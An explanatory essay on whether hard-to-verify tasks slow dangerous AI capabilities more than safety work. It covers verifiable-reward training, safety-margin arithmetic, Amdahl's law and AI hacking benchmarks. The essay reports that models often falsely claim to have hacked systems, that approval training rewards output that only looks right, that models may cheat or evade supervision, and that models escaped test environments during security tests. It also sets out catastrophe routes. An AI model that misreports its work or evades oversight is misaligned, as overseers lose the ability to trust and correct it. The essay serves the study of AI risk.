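# Do hard-to-verify tasks slow dangerous AI capabilities enough to give safety work more time?

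## What makes a task hard to verify, and why would that slow an AI?

A task is hard to verify if finding out whether it succeeded is slow, expensive or dangerous, or if people are likely to dispute the answer. In business strategy, for example, a company may need years to learn whether a plan was good, and its directors may still disagree about how much of the result was luck. A task is checkable if people can establish success quickly, cheaply and with little dispute, as they can with a sudoku or a program that has to sort a list. AI researchers also call hard-to-verify tasks "fuzzy" and checkable tasks "crisp".

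The difference matters for AI safety because of how developers train AI systems. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Developers then improve it through practice, which requires a way to mark the results. Progress has been fast where marking is easy. Some people therefore hope that the skills an AI would need to cause a catastrophe, such as strategy, persuasion and research judgement, will come late, leaving safety researchers more time to prepare. Others reply that hacking, parts of biology and AI engineering are already easy enough to mark, and that AI safety research is itself very hard to mark.

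### How a model learns from a checkable task

The relevant training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, named in *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training openly published language models. Until then, developers had usually trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the score. *Tulu 3* replaced the second model with a simple function that checks the answer. This function is a verifier, which is any program, test or procedure that scores an attempt at a task.

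Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, with three tests to check it. For the list 3, 1, 2, the function must return 2; for 4, 4, 1, it must return 1; and for −5, −2, it must return −5. Real training sets look much like this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), for example, used a public collection of small Python problems with three tests each.

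The model first writes a batch of attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question to train a well-known reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The verifier then runs every attempt against the tests. In a teaching example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program gets three seconds to run and earns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. An attempt that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry would pass on 3, 1, 2 and on −5, −2. It would fail on 4, 4, 1, where it would return 4, so it would earn 0.

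DeepSeek's method then subtracts the batch's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the word choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failures less likely, with limits on how far one step can move the model. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, which makes more than five million scored attempts, and no person had to mark any of them. Over the run, the model's first-try accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

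If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. The model also learns only what the verifier measures. A program that stores the three expected answers would pass all three tests but be useless on any other list. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) formally states that passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for code to be correct.

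*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where the method applies. Mathematics has an unusually strict verifier in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Once Lean accepts a proof, people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Lean does not check whether the theorem was worth proving, so even mathematics has a part that is hard to verify.

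### Why checkability helps twice

A checkable task gives developers a score to train a model on, and it also lets the model check its own work while doing the task. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, described this second advantage in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where "SWE" stands for software engineering. The model writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and runs them again. A model that thought to try the list 4, 4, 1 would find the flaw in its sorting method without help. Bad decisions along the way matter less because later tests expose them, and the model can keep improving the result for as long as someone pays for the computing time.

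A developer can sometimes score a task in training even though the model cannot easily check its own work on it. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of experiments that laboratories have already run, but the model would have no results to check its prediction against when the experiment is new. Greenblatt therefore ranks tasks in three tiers: those the model can check for itself, those a developer can score in training but the model cannot easily check, and those that are hard to check at all. In his experience, performance drops much more between the first and second tiers than between the second and third. If that is right, being able to score a skill in training is not enough to bring it up to the level of AI coding. He treats the need for new ideas as a separate difficulty, because a model has less to improve in small steps when a task depends on one clever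 insight.

Researchers often express such differences as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised the measure, usually at a 50% success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of one day completes about half of the tasks that take an expert a day. Greenblatt points out that the failures mostly reflect differences between tasks, so the same model may complete some day-long tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

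A time horizon therefore always depends on the set of tasks. Greenblatt's estimate for checkable software work that needs few new ideas was many times longer than the figure for METR's own mixed set. But a published horizon may overstate how much of an expert's actual work a model could take over. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems, argues that all existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, while long software projects done by people are full of them.

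### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the pattern into a general rule: how easily developers can train an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His law rests on five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
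2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

The second-largest-number task easily meets the first three. It meets the fourth to the extent that its tests are thorough, and the fifth if the score is the share of tests passed. Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. Wei notes that reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but a good set of tests written in advance makes every later check quick.

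*Verifiability*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a shorter list of conditions. A model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Wei's list does not include the fresh start. Unlike a chess program, which can replay a position a million times, a diplomat cannot rerun a negotiation, because the other side remembers the last attempt. Karpathy expects creative and strategic tasks to lag, along with those that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Both writers connect this to jaggedness, which means that a model is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

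Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers proposed over the past decade. This supports his prediction about checkable tasks better than it supports the proportional law. Wei himself notes that a benchmark without the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so the record has few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with the many checkable ones that AI has mastered.

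The verifier also does not need to be perfect. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a small model, on 374 of the Python problems and raised its average test score on 90 others from about 0.49 to 0.90. They then corrupted the verifier by reversing all the results in a batch with probability p. A reversed batch pushes the model in the wrong direction, so the average push is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.2, the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of its full strength. Late in training, the model's scores stayed within about one percentage point of those from training with the uncorrupted verifier, although the statistical uncertainty allowed for a loss of nearly three points.

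Results were less consistent when the tests were replaced with a judge, another language model that read the code and guessed whether it would pass. The best score was 0.87 with a larger judge and 0.70 with a smaller one, each in a single run. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but a likely explanation is that random errors cancel out over many attempts, while a judge with a blind spot rewards the same mistake every time.

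### Four kinds of difficulty

A task can fall short of Wei's conditions for quite different reasons, and the reason affects how long the difficulty is likely to last.

Some tasks are hard to verify because their results come slowly. Wei's example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. Plans for a company or an army have the same problem. The results do eventually arrive, but a model that had to wait years for each score would get very little practice.

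Other results are expensive or slow to check. Greenblatt's example is making a full-scale AI training run more efficient. Small experiments help, but only expensive ones show whether the change works at full size. Slow checks can matter even for ordinary programming. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that checks on software engineering tasks took so long that DeepSeek had not used reinforcement learning on them at large scale, and that the model therefore improved little on those tasks.

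In a third group of tasks, people dispute the result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of deciding what a research paper implies, on which reasonable experts may disagree. A task does not belong in this group just because it lacks a written rule. People recognise a bus in a picture at once, though nobody can easily specify what makes a picture show one. The problem arises when human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a light-carrying "aether" that does not exist. Training on human approval then rewards work that looks right, even if it is wrong. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reports that in hard-to-check fields, how good AI output seems is improving faster than how good it is. This is one user's impression, but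 it is what one would expect from training on approval.

Finally, a test may be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works but may kill the patient. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict its effect in the body. The note calls a task "unsafe to verify" when the direct test could cause the harm in question. It focuses mainly on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, where the direct test would be to release a powerful system and see whether it turns on its makers.

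Many real tasks combine several of these difficulties. A drug trial, for example, is slow, costly and dangerous. Cost alone is the difficulty most likely to be overcome early, because an expensive check still returns a result that everyone can trust. Computing gets cheaper, and companies will pay for checks that lead to valuable products. Developers can also train on small, cheap versions of a task and hope the skill carries over to large ones, which Greenblatt thinks might not be very hard to achieve. DeepSeek's difficulty with software was of this kind, and by the spring of 2026 Greenblatt was seeing AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months.

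Money helps much less with the other three. A bigger budget does not shorten the wait for an outcome that takes ten years. If experts disagree, a company can hire more of them and still have no agreed answer to train on. Each additional run of a dangerous test is another chance of causing the harm.

### The hopeful argument and the reply

The hope that hard-to-verify tasks will buy time rests on three premises, and it needs all of them:

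1. AI systems acquire hard-to-verify skills later than checkable ones.
2. Catastrophe requires hard-to-verify skills.
3. Safety work is not delayed as much as the dangerous skills are.

The argument for a lag is that models get less practice at tasks that developers cannot score, and cannot correct themselves as they work on them. This lag could delay catastrophe if, as *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues, AI agents will pose no existential risk until they match humans at real-world strategy. The skills they would need include predicting how people and groups will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying a plan through years of changing circumstances. However, the essay's author expects the danger to follow soon after AI reaches that level.

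Supporters can point out that much safety work consists of checkable tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment. They can also draw on *Can we safely automate alignment research* by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk. Carlsmith notes that the difficulty of evaluating research slows work on more capable AI as well as work on alignment. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into solving this problem because it also holds back many profitable uses of AI.

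Defenders of the opposing view challenge each premise, and say that the lag may be partly an illusion. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over about three years, on reproducing an experiment from a safety paper, and graded each attempt against 14 requirements. Judged simply as pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear all at once, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a verifier could not have told better ones from worse, so the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023. The study covers only one task, which involves a lot of coding, but the same could be true of skills that look unverifiable now.

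Opponents also doubt that an AI needs strategic skill to cause a catastrophe. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, a program that speeds up AI training can be timed, and parts of biology have clear tests too. An AI that excelled only at such tasks might do great harm if people supplied the strategy, or it might speed up AI research until AI systems gained the missing skills.

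Opponents think hard-to-verify tasks may delay safety work the most. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in research on making AI more capable. Benchmarks or the market eventually show whether a doubtful idea for making a model more capable worked, but an idea for making a very powerful system safe may get no such test until people already depend on it.

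## When would a slowdown give safety work more time?

A slowdown gives safety work more time only if it delays dangerous capabilities by more than it delays the safety work. Suppose hard-to-verify tasks set all AI progress back by a year, including the AI tools that safety researchers use. If the researchers depend on those tools for everything, the danger and the protection against it both arrive a year later, so safety work gets no extra time.

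The quantity that matters is the safety margin:

safety margin = date a dangerous capability becomes usable − date the safety work it calls for is ready

A margin of +4 months means the protection is in place four months before anyone needs it, while a margin of −6 months means people can use the capability for six months before the protection exists. If a bottleneck delays the danger by D months and the safety work by S months, the margin changes by D − S, so it grows only if D is larger than S. Evidence that AI will be slow to learn strategy helps us estimate D only for dangers that need strategy, and it doesn't help us estimate S.

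S depends on how heavily the safety work relies on AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. AI does little to speed up building factories, so slower AI progress would delay new viruses more than it would delay vaccine manufacturing. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so slower AI progress could hold back both.

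Alignment research could resemble either case. In *can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith worries most that AI labour will rapidly speed up work on more capable AI while safety work still waits for a few slow humans. Slower AI would help a lot in that case, because it would hold back only the capabilities work. But Carlsmith proposes having AI systems do much of the alignment research, and the more that plan succeeds, the more a general slowdown in AI would slow safety work too.

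### Slowest steps and fastest routes

The date of danger needs some care, because there is more than one way to cause a catastrophe. Call each way a route, and suppose that every route consists of steps that are all necessary. A route opens only when its slowest step becomes possible. The danger as a whole arrives as soon as the fastest route opens:

date of danger = minimum over routes of (maximum over steps of the date each step becomes possible)

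A route to a dangerous capability opens only when the last skill it needs arrives, so one late skill can keep it closed. This supports the hopeful argument. However, the danger begins when the first route opens, and a late skill does not delay routes that do not need it. Uncertainty strengthens both effects. Suppose each step is equally likely to become possible in month 12 or month 24, independently of the others, for an average of month 18. A route that needs two such steps opens in month 21 on average. If there are instead two routes that need one such step each, the first opens in month 15 on average.

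The economist Charles Jones describes a similar contrast in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Faster growth requires machines to take over nearly all the "weak links" in production, the tasks that limit everything else. Computers have become vastly faster since the 1970s, for example, but productivity has risen far less because people still have to decide what to compute. A person who wants to do harm, however, may need to break only one link. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which someone could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Uneven progress in AI could therefore delay its economic benefits without delaying its dangers.

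The formula's accuracy depends on its list of routes and steps. Analysts will date the danger too late if they overlook a cruder plan that needs no strategy, or if they treat a step as necessary when an attacker could replace it with money, patience or many low-effort attempts.

### An invented example

These numbers are made up to show how the parts fit together. Route A has only checkable tasks, such as finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. AI can do all of them by month 18. Route B needs some software work, which AI can also do by month 18, and a long-term strategy. If strategy were as easy to train as coding, AI could do it by month 15, so route B would also open in month 18. Safety work would be ready in month 24, so both margins would be −6 months.

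Now suppose that strategy is hard to verify, and that AI masters it only in month 36. Route B is delayed until then. Safety work is also delayed, from month 24 to month 32, because it includes hard-to-verify tasks that AI helps less with. Route A's timing doesn't change.

| Situation | Route A opens | Route B opens | Safety work ready | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 24 | −6 | −6 |
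| Bottleneck | Month 18 | Month 36 | Month 32 | −14 | +4 |
| Bottleneck, but people supply the strategy | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 32 | −14 | −14 |

For route B, the bottleneck delays the danger by 18 months and the safety work by 8, so the margin improves by 10 months. For route A, it delays the safety work by the same 8 months but leaves the date of danger at month 18, so the world is exposed to route A for 14 months instead of 6. If people supply the strategy themselves, route B opens as soon as the software work is possible, and its margin also falls to −14 months.

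The example simplifies by using a single date for all safety work. The protection against route A might be better software, and the protection against route B might be an AI that reliably refuses to seek power, so the two could be ready at very different times. If the safety work for route A were itself checkable, the bottleneck would not delay it, and the margin for A would remain at −6, no better than without the bottleneck.

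### Can a few slow tasks hold back all AI development?

Route A stayed at month 18 because the example assumed that the bottleneck affected only strategy. But AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If a few hard-to-verify tasks slowed that work as a whole, all remaining capabilities would arrive later, including the checkable ones.

The usual argument for such a limit is Amdahl's law. It takes its name from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then:

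overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an AI development team spends 90% of its time writing code and running experiments, and 10% deciding which experiments are worth running. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the team works about 5.3 times faster overall. If AI makes them instantaneous, the team still works only ten times faster, because the decisions take as long as before. A safety team that spends 40% of its time on such decisions could never work more than 2.5 times faster. This limit slows both teams, but it slows the safety team more, so AI development pulls further ahead.

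Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that 26% measured working time, and AI gave no help with the rest, the work could go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI does help with the rest, so the true limit is higher, but once the share approached 100%, the limit would still depend heavily on any small remainder of slow work.

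Since at least 2025, people have disputed how far Amdahl's law applies to AI research. That year the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its model projected that AI research would run 25 times faster once a superhuman AI researcher existed, and eventually 2,000 times faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that such speeds are possible only if AI accelerates practically every activity involved. Developing an AI model includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and forming an impression of how the model behaves. Some of these activities would surely take longer to automate than others.

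The forecasters had already answered a version of this objection. They argued that AI could more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments, even if it did not help run them any faster. The critic replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that real development has many parts and AI cannot make up for slowness in all of them.

Much of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Greenblatt pointed out that *AI 2027* defined its superhuman researcher by its weakest relevant skill, so an AI still held up by some human-only task would not yet qualify. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after AI reached that level. The critic instead questioned how long it would take to get there, and thought this depended largely on progress in messy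 tasks without easily verifiable rewards. Amdahl's law therefore doesn't settle the original question, because it describes how much a slow task limits overall progress but gives no reason to think the task will stay slow.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns this into a model that uses data on recent AI progress. Let L be the number of human researchers, α the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ a number between 0 and 1 for how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With unlimited AI labour, the most research the system can produce is:

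ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0, every task is indispensable, and automating 90% of them raises the ceiling to ten times L, as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61, automating the same share raises it to more than 360 times L. So the two sides could agree on how much of the work AI can do and still expect very different speeds.

There is a ceiling in either case, so progress can keep accelerating only if the human-only share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI time horizons removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. In the model, AI must also sufficiently increase the amount of research done with each unit of computing power. Tadepalli ran the model with many combinations of plausible inputs, and progress became self-accelerating in 49% of them. The only obstacle was too little improvement in research per unit of computing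 power in 37%, and human-only tasks in 7%. Tadepalli does not treat these shares as probabilities, because the data are too uncertain.

The 7% may also understate the problem of hard-to-verify work. The model ranks tasks by difficulty according to how long they take a human expert, using METR's set of software and research tasks. An hour of judging whether a research direction is promising therefore counts as easier than a week of programming, though AI might learn to do the programming first. Chan and colleagues find only indirect evidence that fast automation could overcome such bottlenecks, and note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

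### How much time would be useful?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build better AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The restriction covers only work on capabilities, so safety researchers could use the new model in the meantime. The rule would delay dangerous capabilities while letting safety work continue, which a natural bottleneck does not necessarily do.

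A 60-day wait for each new model can delay dangerous capabilities by more or less than 60 days. Research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, but the delays add up because the company has to wait again for each new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and an AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

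Pausing one activity can achieve even less if the others continue. Anthropic also postponed a large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

By this standard, a bottleneck that widened the safety margin by two or three months would be worth about as much as a measure that a leading developer wants to write into law, though that does not make it enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months earlier, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In the invented example, route B's 10-month gain would be substantial by the first standard and modest by the other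 two.

All of these figures assume that somebody does the safety work, and when it is ready depends on when people start and how much effort they put in. If a developer in the example heard that route B was closed until month 36 and delayed its safety work by a year, the work would be ready in month 44 instead of month 32. The margin for B would drop from +4 to −8 months, even though the forecast about strategy was correct.

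Extra time also helps safety work more at some moments than at others. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to understand the risks of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A delay caused by hard-to-verify tasks could come at a better moment, when models were already very strong at easy-to-verify tasks but still poor at strategy. Researchers could then study how such models cheat or evade supervision before models became good at strategy.

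A rule that delays AI deployment can also require that the extra time be spent on safety work. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the safety researcher annawang proposes that a company first file a digital fingerprint of a new model with an auditor. For a fixed period afterwards, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, its staff could use the model only for safety testing. When capabilities slow because tasks are hard to verify, no such requirement applies. Carlsmith warns that safety work could fail for lack of computing power, staff or money even if AI systems could do most of the research, and a delay in AI systems' strategic skill would not provide any of these.

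## Did checkable results make AI hacking skill grow so fast?

Hacking is the closest real match to route A in the invented example, because most of its technical steps can be checked. AI systems have become good at it very quickly. By late 2026, OpenAI's best models could break into a simulated company network that specialists had spent five months building and securing. Easy scoring could explain this speed, but models also became much better at programming and reasoning over the same period, so their hacking skill may be a by-product of that wider progress.

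### How testers score an attack

The simplest way to test hacking skill is to hide a secret, called a flag, where nobody can reach it without breaking the system's security. A model that submits the correct flag must have broken in. To test whether a model can find a flaw in a program, testers run the program on an input the model supplies and see whether it crashes. For longer attacks, they build a network of simulated computers, called a cyber range, and set an objective such as taking control of one part of it. A program can score all of these tests.

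*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses flags to check 898 tasks built from flaws in real software. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid. If the exploit works, the model can read a flag. The test system newly generates each flag, so the model cannot have memorised it in training.

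The researchers switched off the usual defences and allowed two hours per task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, succeeded on 54, and none of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. The researchers then turned the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

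These tasks meet most of the conditions Wei and Karpathy listed. The flag is either right or wrong, a computer can check it instantly, and many copies of the target can run at once. The model can also reset the target after a failed attempt, which an intruder on a real network cannot do. However, a flag cannot be used to rank incomplete attempts. The ExploitBench benchmark addresses this by dividing an exploit into 16 stages, from triggering the flaw to gaining full control. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini triggered about half of the benchmark's 41 flaws but never gained full control. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero every time, but with the stages a developer can see where the model got stuck and train it on the missing skill.

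### Where scoring goes wrong

Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd. The main problem he describes is that real programs contain several flaws. If training rewards any crash, a model can keep earning the reward by finding the same easy flaw. If the developer instead tells the model which flaw to look for, the model no longer learns to search.

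Even carefully prepared test programs can contain flaws their designers did not know about. Brumley reports that a hacking contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, cost $60 million to design, yet half of its hand-built programs had such flaws. His solution is to ask the model for every flaw it can find. The verifier reruns each submission, groups those that expose the same flaw, and gives credit only for distinct flaws. Submissions that trigger nothing lower the score. He prefers this to having another language model judge the submissions, because models often claim to have hacked a system when they have not.

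ExploitGym had the same problem with extra flaws. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one in the task. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a different flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore needed AI judges to read the record of each successful attempt and decide which flaw the model had used. They tested two judges on 58 attempts that people had labelled. One judge agreed with the human labels on all 58 attempts and the other on 56.

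Such mistakes matter to researchers who want to measure or teach a particular skill, but much less to attackers, who rarely care which flaw lets them in. The flag alone is therefore a good measure of what an attacker wants, even when it poorly reflects the skill the benchmark's designers meant to test.

### How fast hacking skill has grown

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public series of measurements from a government body. It estimates time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but focuses on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

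In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That change raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend.

AISI could not tell whether these two models reflected a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

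Leaving out any single model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills in a long attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version had failed there, though AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary computers, not the industrial part. Both networks were small and undefended,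 and the models started with access to them.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the first results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and $429.

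The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automatic protection software but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Like the DARPA contest's organisers, the range's builders had also unintentionally added a flaw, a mistake in the network's settings that let the models reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones.

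These advantages do not explain why the newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have completed much of the attack and still counted as a failure, so the progress may have been less sudden than it looks. The result does show that an AI can defeat a small, carefully secured network that nobody is monitoring.

### Practice at hacking, or better programming?

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. This is plausible, because understanding a program well enough to repair it provides much of the knowledge needed to break it. Growth rates also support this explanation. AISI calculates from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to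 AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. If training on hacking had been the main cause, hacking skill would probably have improved faster than other software skills.

Some companies train models directly on hacking. Brumley reports supplying some of them with up to 10,000 training environments a month, built from newly discovered flaws so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. He does not claim full credit for the models' progress, and the number of environments does not measure how much they helped.

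Even if hacking skill is entirely a by-product, checkable results may still be the underlying cause, because scored practice at programming could have produced the skill indirectly. The by-product explanation counts against checkable results only if the skill came from something that needs no verifier, such as training a larger model on more text. Comparing finished models cannot settle this, because each one differs from the last in many ways. A better experiment would be to give scored programming practice to only one of two copies of the same model, then compare how well they hack.

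Checkable results also help a model during an attack, however it acquired its skill, as Greenblatt described for software work. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. They could keep working for many hours because they could tell from the network's responses which ideas were wrong.

The same advantage may explain why AI has improved more clearly at some parts of hacking than at others. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills. An exploit that runs proves that the flaw is real, while a model that only points to suspicious code may be wrong. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models write exploits, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier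 trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found it much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at that, and the surge in discoveries after its release may partly reflect higher spending. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms, apparently because it could check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

But a checkable task is of little use to a model that cannot learn from its failed attempts. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task instead of two, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks, nearly all within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after two hours. Both models had the same flags to find, so the difference must lie in the models.

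Another result from ExploitGym suggests that general progress does not always carry over to hacking. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had decided that the flaw was unusable, so it may have lacked persistence more than skill.

The evidence best fits the view that checkable results helped AI hacking skill grow through practice at programming and through feedback during attacks. We don't know how much direct practice at hacking added. The answer changes little for the safety margin, because hard-to-verify tasks did not hold back the technical core of hacking, whichever cause was strongest.

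### What is still hard to score

An intruder attacking a real organisation usually has to avoid detection by people who are looking for it, and tests without live defenders cannot measure that skill. But developers can score part of it by checking whether automatic protection software raises an alarm. The security company Irregular includes evasion among its short challenges, as its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in that set at least once.

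Human defenders are a much harder test. They react differently each time, and they may watch an intruder quietly before acting, so an attacker that sees no response can't assume it has escaped notice. Paying skilled staff to defend a network through thousands of training attempts would also be expensive. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, and stealth will become easier to score if software can imitate a security team well enough. Some real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy. When models from four companies reached outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

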